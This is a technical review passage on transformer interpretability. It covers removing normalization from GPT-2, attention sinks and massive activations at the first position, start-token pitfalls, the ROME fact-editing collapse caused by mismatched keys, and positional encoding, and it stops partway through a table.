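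Changing one normalization step at a time, with some training after each, worked much better. Heimersheim started with the inputs to the MLP layers, then moved on to the inputs to the queries and keys, then the values, and left the final normalization until near the end. The process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one processor. The best resulting model had a loss of 2.90 on the Pile, compared with 2.85 for a normal GPT-2 small with the same amount of extra training. Heimersheim estimated that shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters would raise the loss by the same amount.

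Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters. To stop the training from becoming unstable, they added a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ × average of (σ − target)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the target is the average σ, excluding the first position and end-of-text tokens. The penalty pushes the scale of the residual stream to be about the same everywhere, so that dividing by a constant does less harm.

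These are the losses on the filtered version of the Pile that they also used to test direct logit attribution:

| Model | Original | Extra training only | Normalization removed | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

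Part of each increase comes from the extra training. Compared with models that had the extra training but kept normalization, removing it raised the loss by about 0.06 in the two smaller models, 0.01 in GPT-2 Large and 0.02 in GPT-2 XL. Longer training did not close the gap, which Baroni and colleagues take as a sign that normalization has a small but lasting benefit. The method also scaled well, since GPT-2 XL has 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but needed less than three times as many training steps.

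Heimersheim concludes that normalization isn't important in language modelling, so treating it as linear "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". The results support the first claim fairly well for GPT-2, at least for average loss, but the second doesn't follow, because retraining changes the model. If the original model used differences in σ to regulate its confidence, the retrained one has to do this another way or not at all, and the penalty reduces these differences. Heimersheim acknowledges in a footnote that the original "absolutely does not work" with fixed averages, but considers it a good sign that the model adapts so easily.

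The failure without retraining doesn't prove that σ carried useful information, either. Each layer learned to work with inputs of a certain size and may break on much larger or smaller ones regardless. The experiment also doesn't directly test the usual practice in interpretability. Heimersheim uses the same fixed averages for every text, whereas researchers who freeze normalization use the σ recorded on the text they are studying.

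### What the retrained models lost

Confidence neurons provide a more direct test, because their proposed mechanism requires normalization. Baroni and colleagues found the same three strongest confidence neurons (1083, 1108 and 3144 in the last MLP layer) in every version of GPT-2 Medium. Setting them to their average values changed the loss in the original model, had a weaker effect in the model given only extra training, and had no effect in the model without normalization. In that last model, the neurons still had large weights and wrote mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores, but this no longer changed the output.

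This is close to what the algebra predicts, given where the neurons write, but it confirms that the neurons have no other way of affecting the output. It also confirms that the original GPT-2 Medium uses its final normalization for something the retrained model can't do in the same way.

The retrained GPT-2 Medium is also overconfident. Its average entropy is 2.53, down from 2.86 in the original. Its calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence in its predictions and how often they are right, rose to 0.034. The paper gives the original's error as 0.0019, which is outside its own confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 and is presumably a misprint for 0.019. If so, the error nearly doubled instead of growing eighteenfold.

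Losing the confidence neurons explains only part of this. In GPT-2 small, ablating the top three in the model with extra training lowered its entropy to that of the model without normalization, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the attention and MLP layers may also perform poorly on inputs whose size varies more. The change was much smaller in GPT-2 XL, where the calibration error rose from 0.022 to 0.025 and extra training alone lowered the entropy more than removing normalization did.

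However, GPT-2 XL without normalization fails badly on three of 10,000 texts from the unfiltered Pile. These three raise its average loss to 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original, even though the median loss is almost the same. They contain characters or character combinations that the retraining data lacked, such as a tab directly after a line break. Soon after these appear, the loss on individual tokens climbs, in the worst cases into the millions.

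The original model can't fail this badly because LayerNorm gives the final vector practically the same length every time, about 40 in GPT-2 XL before the fixed weights γ and β are applied. This limits how far apart two logits can be, and so how large the loss can get. When the model divides by a constant instead, an abnormally long vector produces correspondingly large logits. Normalization therefore protects the model on unfamiliar input. The average loss on the filtered Pile doesn't reflect this benefit, because the filter removes texts with unfamiliar tokens. The three smaller models had no such breakdown on the unfiltered Pile, so the method doesn't inevitably cause one.

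### Newer models

Baroni and colleagues leave models newer than GPT-2 to future work. Some of these models use RMSNorm and also normalize the queries and keys inside each attention head, which GPT-2 doesn't do, so removing all normalization from them could be harder.

Other researchers train models without normalization from the start. *Stronger Normalization Free Transformers* (2026) replaces it with Derf, an S-shaped function with a few learned parameters that acts on each entry of a vector separately. Models with Derf outperformed models with LayerNorm on images, text, speech and DNA sequences. High performance evidently doesn't require normalization, but these models are no closer to the additive picture in the 2021 equations. Components no longer affect one another through a shared scale, but the effect of adding to an entry still depends on what other components have added to it, because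 the curve flattens for large values. With the plain error function on which Derf is based, a component that adds 1 to an entry raises the output by 0.84 if the entry was 0, but by only 0.15 if it was already 1.

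## The start token and the first position

In an ordinary GPT-2, the residual stream vector at the first position is far longer than at any other, and many attention heads give that position a large share of their weight whatever word it holds. After Baroni and colleagues removed normalization from GPT-2, the first position no longer stood out. The 2021 equations leave out position, so they don't show that the first position behaves differently.

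### What happens at the first position

Attention heads in GPT-style models can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. At the first position, a head has just one token to attend to, so the softmax gives that token a weight of 1. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the resulting asymmetry, in which every later token can attend to the first token but the first token receives nothing from any other. If the model always has the same start token there, then at each layer the vector at that position is identical for every text.

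The vector also grows very long. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium its length jumped from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, making it close to ten times as long as the vectors at other positions. They traced this jump to attention. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traced similar jumps in Pythia 410M and LLaMA3 8B to MLP layers, so the cause seems to differ between models.

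A few entries account for nearly all the length. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call these entries massive activations and define them loosely as entries larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In one LLaMA2-7B example, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. Massive activations appear in the same few coordinates each time. GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B have them only at the first position. LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first full stop or line break, and models such as Mistral-7B have them at punctuation marks and words like "and" and "of".

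Normalization leaves little information about the word in a vector with a few very large entries. Across 100 texts, the two largest entries in LLaMA2-7B averaged about 2,557 and −1,507 and varied by only 5% or 6%. These two entries are so large that RMSNorm divides all 4,096 entries by about 46, which shrinks a typical entry of 0.2 to 0.004. Later layers therefore receive nearly the same input from the first position, whatever the text begins with.

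An attention sink is a position that receives much attention although it contributes little content. For a text of T tokens, researchers measure it like this:

- sink score of a head = (1/T) Σ_i A_i1, the average weight that the head gives the first position
- sink rate = the share of heads with a sink score of at least 0.3

The threshold means little for very short texts. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first position a weight of 1/i from position i. Its sink score is 1.3% in a text of 512 tokens but 31% in a text of nine, which is high enough for the head to count as a sink.

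Baroni and colleagues measured a sink rate of 55.3% in the original GPT-2 Medium and 45.3% in the version without normalization, using texts of up to 512 tokens. Without normalization, the first vector's length stayed between about 300 and 500 at every layer, so most of the sinks survived without the unusually long vector. The retraining penalty can't be the only reason for the shorter vector, because Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without the penalty.

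### Why heads rest there

The simplest explanation for why heads attend to the start token is that attention weights must sum to one and every later position can attend to the first. If the value vector there is small, a head that attends mostly to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Sun and colleagues found that the attention scores between ordinary tokens were often negative, while the scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. If the first position has a score of 1 and each of 99 other positions has a score of −5, the first position gets about 80% of the attention.

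Sun and colleagues also argue that massive activations work as biases, constants that the model needs regardless of the input. They tested this by changing the massive activations in the layer where they first appear, then running the remaining layers as normal. The table below shows perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
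|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to their average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The model needs the constant that the unusual entries supply, but those entries carry almost no information about the text. Either ablation alone would mislead a researcher, because setting the entries to zero suggests that they are indispensable, while replacing them with their averages suggests that they don't matter.

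Another explanation is that sinks help keep vectors distinct in deep models. Every attention layer blends information from different positions, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. Attention to a position with little content slows this down. Several of Queipo-de-Llano's collaborators had proposed this earlier in 2025, after finding that a change to one early token spread less to the rest of the text when a sink was present.

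All of these explanations could be true together. Because attention weights must sum to one, a head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is useful to it. Massive activations help make the first position the place for that weight, and this may be useful because it reduces mixing between tokens.

The evidence on whether massive activations cause the sinks is mixed. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first MLP layer adds to the start token in LLaMA3 8B, the sink rate fell from between 0.85 and 1 to zero. Baroni and colleagues found that most sinks remained in GPT-2 without normalization, but they had retrained the model, so it could have learned another way to produce sinks. LLaMA3 was not retrained. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also report exceptions in their own models, including sinks that persisted after the intervention had removed the other effects of massive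 activations.

The start token and the first position contribute separately to attention sinks. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the start token with the token at position 16 in three models. A sink appeared at position 16, and the first position kept one whose strength varied between models. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that models without a start token also develop sinks at the first position.

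*BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process images and text, cites an argument that the sink holds global information and shapes the output, rather than being empty. If each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, a sink at the first position can't hold information about the particular text or image that follows. Later sinks, such as those on uninformative image patches, aren't restricted in this way.

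### Newer designs

Some recent models give each head another way to do nothing. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, every head has a learned number b that competes with the attention scores:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_m exp(s_im))

The weights on actual tokens can now sum to less than one. If b is 1 and all 100 tokens in view have a score of −5, those tokens together receive 20% of the weight, and the other 80% is not assigned to any token.

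Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found massive activations in gpt-oss-20B, along with first-position sinks, particularly in the middle layers, even though the model has a learned number that can absorb attention. They suspect this happens because the learned number has no value vector. Without one, it can't supply a constant output, so the model may still need the start token for that. Sun and colleagues had tried giving each head both a learned key and a learned value, and models trained this way did not develop massive activations.

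Gated attention multiplies part of a head's computation by a learned factor that can be close to zero. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, such a gate can take over the sink's role of switching heads off. But *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) shows that a gate can shrink the largest activations while the sink remains. It cites an experiment in which a gate on the value vectors cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, while the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. In the paper's own comparison, a gate halved the largest activations without clearly changing the attention on the first token. Researchers studying a new model therefore need to measure both, because neither can be inferred from the other or from the name of the design.

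### Attention maps read as importance

Even before the 2021 framework, researchers often drew maps of attention weights and took a large weight to mean that a token was important. This is the best-established error related to sinks. A token's contribution also depends on the length of its transformed value vector. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2.

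Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, corrected this by writing a head's output as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where α_ij is the attention weight and f applies the value and output matrices. Instead of α alone, they measured the length of α f(x). They applied this to BERT, an older language model whose heads can look in both directions. Its main sinks are the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage, so this is evidence about sinks in general and not about the first position.

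Earlier work had found that BERT's heads gave separators a great deal of attention, but that changing these weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained why, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. When the attention weight α on a separator was large, its vector f(x) tended to be small, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The separators contributed little, as measured by the length of α f(x).

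Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the correction on a German-to-English translation model, where one can check the answers. They used attention alone to work out which German word corresponds to which English word. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 using the weights and 25.0 using the weighted vectors, compared with 28.4 for an established alignment tool. But most of the improvement over the usual method came from changing which English word they matched to the attended German word. A model that has just received "a" and is about to write "student" may attend to the German word for either. The usual method matched the attended word to the coming word, which gave an error rate of 47.7 using the weights. Matching it to the word just received lowered the rate to 29.8. Ignoring the value vectors was therefore only part of why attention had looked like a poor guide to translation.

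This refutation came from other researchers, and the 2021 framework paper accepted it. Elhage and colleagues cite Kobayashi and colleagues where they introduce their value-weighted diagrams, which account for heads at rest. Anyone who learned to read raw attention maps as measures of importance either learned it from other work or overlooked this part of the paper. Weighting by vector length is still an incomplete remedy, because a long vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use.

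### Averages, probes and sparse autoencoders

A single very long vector can distort any statistic that treats all positions alike. Suppose the vector at the first position has a length of 3,600 and all others have a length of 400, roughly as in GPT-2 Medium:

| | 10 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length with the first position | 720 | 406 |
| Average length without it | 400 | 400 |
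| First position's share of the total squared length | 90% | 14% |

Short prompts, which interpretability researchers often use, are affected most. Baroni and colleagues excluded the first position from their retraining target as a precaution, and they don't report a wrong result that this corrected.

The last row of the table matters for sparse autoencoders because researchers often judge them by how much of the squared length they reproduce. If a model always has the same start token, the first vector is always the same, so an autoencoder can learn to reproduce it with a single feature. If the autoencoder does this perfectly but captures only half of the squared length at every other position, its score should be 50%. Including the first position in the evaluation raises the score to 57% on texts of 512 tokens and to 95% on texts of ten. These figures show how large the distortion could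 become, but they are not evidence that any published score is distorted.

One kind of sparse autoencoder includes a lookup table with a fixed vector for every token in the vocabulary, so that it doesn't have to learn a separate feature for each token. An obvious way to fill the table is to run the model on each token alone, which puts every token in the first position. In a comparison on GPT-2 and Gemma models, vectors obtained this way were less similar to the token's vectors in ordinary text than vectors obtained with a start token in front. Even the vector of a random, unrelated token in the second position was more similar. Autoencoders trained on GPT-2 with the one-token vectors also reproduced the model's internal vectors less accurately. The original version of the lookup table already used a start token to avoid this problem, so the comparison measured an error that the original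 method did not make.

Probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. If a model has a start token, a probe that uses only the first position can't do better than guessing, because the vector there never changes. If a probe instead uses the average over a text, its input partly encodes the text's length, because the first position contributes its own vector divided by the number of tokens. That contribution has a magnitude of 360 for ten tokens and 7 for 512. If honest answers in a dataset were shorter than deceptive ones, a probe could seem to detect deception while responding to length. This too follows from arithmetic, and no published result is known to be wrong for this reason.

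### When one vector makes a whole text look compressed

Measures of how similar or varied a text's vectors are can be even more sensitive. Researchers had found that these vectors seem to occupy very few directions in the middle layers of language models, and called this a compression valley. One explanation was that the model discards unneeded information there. The usual measure stacks the vectors of a text into a matrix, with one row per token, and computes

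H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

where p_j is the share of the total squared length that lies along the matrix's j-th main direction. A low entropy H means that a few directions dominate.

If three words have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, the entropy is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three vectors. Adding a first position with a vector of length 100, at right angles to the other three, lowers the entropy to 0.004 bits, although the three words are as different from one another as before.

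Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved the general version. If c is the squared length of the first vector divided by the total squared length of the others, the largest share p_1 is at least

(c + α) / (c + 1)

where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the other vectors point along the same line as the first. When c is large, p_1 is close to 1 whatever α is. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, this bound came close to the measured values. In LLaMA3 8B, the entropy normally dropped to 0.02 bits, but stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits when the researchers stopped the first vector from growing.

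They present this as the mechanism behind compression valleys and don't call the earlier findings an error. The earlier measurements were correct for the matrix as a whole, but the theorem weakens one natural interpretation of them, that the words' own vectors have become simpler. The experiment doesn't settle whether those vectors became simpler, because stopping the growth also removed the attention sinks and so changed what later layers computed. A more direct test would be to leave the first row out of the matrix in an otherwise unchanged model.

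The same problem affects another argument in the paper. Classifiers trained on internal vectors worked best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that these tasks benefit from compression. They may be right, but if one long vector produces most of the low entropy, the entropy is weak evidence about the vectors that hold the content.

### Adding, omitting or misplacing the start token

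Whether a text begins with a start token often depends on a software setting, such as the default in TransformerLens. On the demo notebook's single test sentence, the logit gaps show that GPT-2 small gives the right name about 860 times the probability of the wrong one with a start token, but only 16 times without. The sentence is an awkward test because it begins with "Claire", which splits into two tokens at the start of a text, and Nanda suspects that this disrupts the relevant circuit. The split occurs in both runs, however, so it can't explain the difference by itself, whereas "Cl" is in the first position only when there is no start token.

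Nanda points out that the problem hardly matters in training, where texts are more than 1,000 tokens long, but does matter for the short prompts that researchers write by hand. In one small model trained with a start token, an induction head's attention pattern changed when the start token was left out and the repeated sequence began at the first position.

An extra start token can also cause trouble. If a researcher converts a question and its answer into tokens separately and then joins them, TransformerLens's default setting puts a second start token in the middle. In the experiment that moved the start token to position 16, the token became a sink there, so a stray one would probably draw attention away from the words around it. The library's documentation tells users to switch the setting off for fragments. When a model's own tokenizer already adds a start token, the library adds or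 removes one to match the user's choice. The setting applies only to text, so a researcher who passes in tokens directly has to include the start token, and could easily compare a run that has one with a run that doesn't without noticing.

Defaults also differ between closely related models. In *bos_token is not added in tokenizing text by default*, a user called khaimai reported that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini tokenizer added a start token and Phi-3-medium's didn't, and asked whether it should. Someone who compared the two models with default settings would have given them different inputs. Neither khaimai's report nor the TransformerLens warnings identifies a published result that was wrong as a consequence, which sets them apart from the failures of the fact-editing method ROME on first words.

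## A fact-editing method that failed on first words

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one fact in a language model by rewriting a single weight matrix. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), partly to test whether they had found where a model stores facts. The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome* ranks their paper among the most influential in prosaic alignment, the branch of AI safety that works with existing kinds of model. In early 2024, researchers found that a single ROME edit could leave a model unable to write coherent text. In GPT-2 XL, almost all of these damaging edits concerned the first word of the prompt.

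### How ROME changes a fact

Meng and colleagues first looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL that recall facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject, so that the model usually gave a wrong answer, and then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Restoring the output of a middle MLP layer at the subject's last token raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention layers.

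They therefore treated a middle MLP layer as a memory. The layer's first matrix and nonlinear function produce a key that represents the subject, k = g(W_in x + b_in). Its second matrix, here called W, turns the key into a value that holds facts about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes the key k, searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaces W with

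Ŵ = W + (v − W k)(C⁻¹ k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹ k)ᵀ k)

The matrix C summarizes the layer's keys on a sample of Wikipedia text, and the formula uses it to disturb other memories as little as possible. The numerator is a matrix, the needed correction v − Wk multiplied by a row vector that responds to the key. The denominator is a single number, which scales the update so that Ŵk is exactly v. For any other key k′, the layer's output changes by

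(v − W k) × (kᵀ C⁻¹ k′) / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

The fraction measures how well k′ matches k. It is 1 for k itself and should be close to 0 for unrelated words.

A word's key also depends on the text before it. Meng and colleagues allowed for this by putting 50 random prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens in front of the subject and averaging the resulting keys.

### Edits that wrecked the model

In January 2024, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli applied ROME many times in a row to GPT-2 XL and to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*). They took the edits from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues had created. Nearly every edit worked until a certain point, sometimes after about 100 edits and sometimes after 1,000. Then the model suddenly forgot the earlier edits and failed at everything else as well.

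The researchers called the edit responsible a "disabling edit". It did the same damage when they made it on the unedited model, so the earlier edits had not caused it. On average, disabling edits changed the weights about 400 times as much as normal ones. The researchers concluded that disabling edits were "a fundamental limitation of ROME". GPT-J also broke down suddenly with MEMIT, a related method that spreads each change over several layers, after about 1,400 edits. But the edit that triggered this breakdown did not do the same damage to the unedited model, and the researchers guessed that spreading the change made MEMIT more stable.

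A month later, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, made each CounterFact edit on a fresh copy of the model and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. They found 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B. The prompts that led to collapse in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J included "Arthur is located in", "Minecraft, created by" and "Canada is a part of the". The most damaged copy of GPT-2 XL scored 53% on a test of physical common sense, compared with 71% for the unedited model and 50% for guessing.

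Averages had hidden these cases because they made up only 77 of 21,919, or 0.35%. The usual test for side effects, which checks whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same, could also mislead. GPT-2 XL passed it after an edit about Motion, an Apple product, although its perplexity had risen to 6,275. It failed after an edit about Vanderbilt University that left its perplexity at a normal 68.

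Yang and colleagues saw no collapses on zsRE, the other standard dataset, probably because the subject rarely comes first in its prompts, which are questions such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?"

Yang and colleagues noticed that most of the harmful prompts for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J began with a common one-word subject, but they did not establish the cause. The same month, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) published another explanation in *WilKE*. They argued that some facts are stored outside the layer that ROME always edits, which is layer 17 in GPT-2 XL and layer 5 in GPT-J. Their method chooses a layer for each fact, and in long series of edits they reported average improvements over existing methods of 46.2% on GPT-2 XL and 67.8% on GPT-J. Their example of the problem, "Thor is affiliated with the", also begins with its subject.

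### Two keys for one word

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found nothing in ROME's formula that could explain the huge updates, so they turned to the code. Two of the three had also written the January paper. They discovered that the code used two different keys for the same subject. One was the average over random prefixes, k̄. The other, k°, came from the prompt alone, without a prefix. The code computed the update as

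(v − W k°)(C⁻¹ k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹ k̄)ᵀ k°)

This is almost the same as the published formula if the two keys are similar, but the denominator can be tiny if they are very different. That can't happen in the same way with a single key, because kᵀC⁻¹k compares the key with itself.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) independently found the same inconsistency and measured its effect. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 in normal cases and 0.04 in collapse cases, while the size of the numerator only about doubled, from 79.91 to 168.55. The updates were so large because the denominator was tiny.

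The algebra also shows why these edits counted as successes. Suppose that k̄ᵀC⁻¹k′ is 0.04 when the subject comes first, 10 when it comes later and 0.1 for some unrelated word. The first number is the measured average and the other two are round figures for illustration. As a multiple of the intended change, the layer's output then shifts by roughly:

| Word in the text | Mixed keys (denominator 0.04) | Consistent averaged keys (denominator 10) |
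|---|---|---|
| Subject as the first word | 1 | 0.004 |
| Subject later in the text | 250 | 1 |
| Unrelated word | 2.5 | 0.01 |

With mixed keys, the edit works perfectly on the original prompt, so anyone who tests only that prompt will see the new fact. But the layer's output for other words is far too large, which ruins the rest of the model's text.

### Why the subject had to come first

The code mixed the keys in every edit, but hardly any edits caused a collapse. Yang and colleagues found that almost all the collapse cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. ROME takes its key from the subject's last token, so a longer name such as "Space Needle" gives a key from a later position. For these one-token subjects, k° comes from the first position, where the token can attend only to itself. The texts used to compute k̄ have prefixes, so the subject never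 comes first in them.

Two checks showed that the unusual keys came from the position, not the words. In GPT-2 XL, the first tokens of ordinary prompts, which had caused no trouble, had the same unusual keys. When the researchers put random text in front of the collapse prompts, the subjects' keys became normal.

The keys of different first tokens were also nearly identical to one another. At layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, their average distance from their common centre was 0.58, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. Up to layer 8, first and later tokens had shown no clear difference. This may explain why Hu and colleagues concluded that the affected facts belonged in an earlier layer, where the two keys would still have been more alike.

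Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B did not collapse on the cases where GPT-2 XL and GPT-J did. The Llama and Mistral tokenizers place a start token before the text, which moves the subject to the second position. When Yang and colleagues removed the start token, all three models collapsed on these cases, and Llama-2-7B's perplexity after an edit was at least 16,280.

Llama-2-7B's own 21 collapse cases had subjects that ended in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." The denominator was tiny here as well, averaging 0.01 instead of 2.63, but Yang and colleagues did not investigate why. The same edits did no harm in four other models, including Llama-3-8B. One possible but untested explanation is that Llama-2-7B has massive activations at the first full stop in a text as well as at the start. If a random prefix contains a full stop, the one in "Jr." is no longer the first, which could make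 the two keys differ.

### The repaired versions

Both groups repaired ROME by using the averaged key throughout, as the 2022 paper prescribes. Gupta and colleagues called this r-ROME, and Yang and colleagues called it C-ROME. Yang and colleagues tested it on each model's collapse cases:

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the unedited model | 68.77 | 49.04 | 33.18 |
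| Worst perplexity, original code | 26,084.66 | 25,909.24 | 10,574.76 |
| Worst perplexity, consistent keys | 70.71 | 51.77 | 33.20 |
| Successful edits, consistent keys | 5.19% | 30.59% | 18.65% |
| Successful edits, with a prefix added in the test as well | 100% | 100% | 91.27% |

The worst perplexity for GPT-2 XL with the original code is uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper gives a different maximum, 179,186. Guessing at random among the 50,257 tokens gives a perplexity of 50,257, so the model is useless in either case.

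Consistent keys prevented the collapse, but most edits no longer worked. In GPT-2 XL, only 4 of the 77 succeeded. The repaired code stores the new fact under the averaged key, which barely matches the key that a subject in first position produces, as the last column of the earlier table shows. Adding a random prefix to the test prompt moves the subject out of first position, and the model then gives the new answer. Even so, the edits carried over to rephrased prompts only 16.88% of the time, compared with 41.88% for normal cases.

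Gupta and colleagues also tried the opposite repair, p-ROME, which uses the key without a prefix throughout. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 62.4% of cases with the original code, 97.9% with r-ROME and 99.9% with p-ROME. For single edits to GPT-2 XL, r-ROME's overall score was no better than the original's (89.18 against 89.35). The failures on first words don't show up in an average over thousands of edits, and neither did the collapses.

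Gradual damage also remained with r-ROME. GPT-J preferred the correct answer about similar subjects in 80.6% of tests when each edit was made on a fresh copy of the model, but in only 59.5% after 5,000 edits in a row.

### Bad code and a bad assumption

Inconsistent code directly caused the collapses. The published formula uses one key throughout, and even the worst perplexity that Yang and colleagues measured with it was close to the unedited model's. The January claim of a fundamental limitation was therefore wrong about these sudden collapses, and two of the three researchers who made it helped refute it.

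Mixing the keys would have been harmless if a word had much the same key wherever it stood, and for more than 99% of the cases in CounterFact, that was close enough to true. Meng and colleagues averaged each word's keys because they knew that keys vary with context, but an average can't represent a word's keys if one of them is radically different, as the key at the first position is in a model without a start token. With correct code, the same assumption would have caused 73 failed edits in GPT-2 XL instead of 77 wrecked models. A programmer who knew that keys at the first position are different might still have mixed up the keys, but would have had a good reason to test one-word subjects.

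The assumption can also fail elsewhere. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compares a subject's keys in an original and a rephrased prompt, for layers 5 to 25 of GPT-J. It links changes in the key to the failure of edits in higher layers to carry over to the new wording. Consistent code can't solve this, because the model computes a different key when the question is reworded.

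### Editing research since the repair

Later work has adopted the fix unevenly. Many researchers run ROME through EasyEdit, a software library of editing methods, and Yang and colleagues had observed the collapses with its version. In April 2024, Gupta asked EasyEdit's maintainers to add the corrected code, r-ROME, and they agreed. In November 2024, EasyEdit announced that it had fixed "computational bugs (related to ROME and MEMIT)" and updated its published results. The announcement doesn't identify the bugs, and the project's news list has no entry for r-ROME.

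Papers from 2026 rarely make clear which version they use. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgments in GPT-2 XL, uses EasyEdit with its default layer, so whether it has the fix depends on the library. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) links its ROME baseline to the original 2022 code, but the link doesn't prove that the researchers ran that code.

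This matters when researchers compare methods. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that ROME lost all its earlier edits within 25 successive edits, on both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, while MEMIT kept all of its edits on GPT-J. It attributes the difference to MEMIT's design for mass editing, much as the January 2024 paper did. r-ROME survived 5,000 edits on GPT-J, so the old code is an obvious possible cause. Other causes are possible too, because a random series of 25 CounterFact edits would include one of GPT-J's 85 collapse cases only about 9% of the time.

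This kind of editing may not be worthwhile even when the code is correct. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* finds that weight-editing methods consistently damage a model's core abilities. A simple alternative that looks up the new facts and leaves the weights unchanged did better in every condition tested.

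## Leaving out position

ROME's edits failed because the first position in a text is unusual. A word's position has less drastic effects later in the text, but it still influences where each attention head attends. The 2021 equations leave position out, and how much this matters depends on how a model encodes position. Most current models encode it differently from the networks in that paper.

### Three ways to encode position

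GPT-2 adds a learned vector p_j to the embedding e_j of the token at position j. Without normalization, the score in a first-layer head is then

s_ij = (e_i + p_i)ᵀ B (e_j + p_j) = e_iᵀ B e_j + e_iᵀ B p_j + p_iᵀ B e_j + p_iᵀ B p_j

where B stands for W_Qᵀ W_K / √d. The first term is the QK matrix entry for the two tokens. The other three depend on position, and the last can make a head attend to the previous token whatever the words are.

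The score splits into the same four terms in the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, which add position vectors only when a head computes its queries and keys. A GPT-2 head can copy p_j to another position along with e_j, but a head in these networks can't, because p_j never enters the residual stream.

With either method, the QK matrix is incomplete but stays the same throughout the text. The matrix was probably good enough for most heads in the one-layer networks. The paper separately presents the few heads that were mainly positional, including one that attended to either the current or the previous token.

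Rotary encoding works differently. It is the most common method today, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026). It splits each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head multiplies a query by a key, only the difference between the two positions remains:

s_ij = q_iᵀ R^(j−i) k_j / √d

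The matrix R rotates pair number m by θ^(−2(m−1)/d) radians, where d is the length of the query. With the usual θ of 10,000, the first pair turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token and the last by about 1/10,000 of a radian. The QK matrix becomes

W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ R^(j−i) W_K W_E

which is a different table for every distance between the tokens.

For example, suppose a head's queries and keys have only two entries. The query for "in" is (1, 0), the key for "keep" is (1, 0) and the key for "bear" is (0, 1). Without rotation, "in" gives "keep" a score of 1 and "bear" a score of 0. With rotation, leaving out the division by √d, the scores are:

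| Distance back from "in" | "keep", 1 radian per token | "bear", 1 radian per token | "keep", 1/10,000 radian per token | "bear", 1/10,000 radian per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
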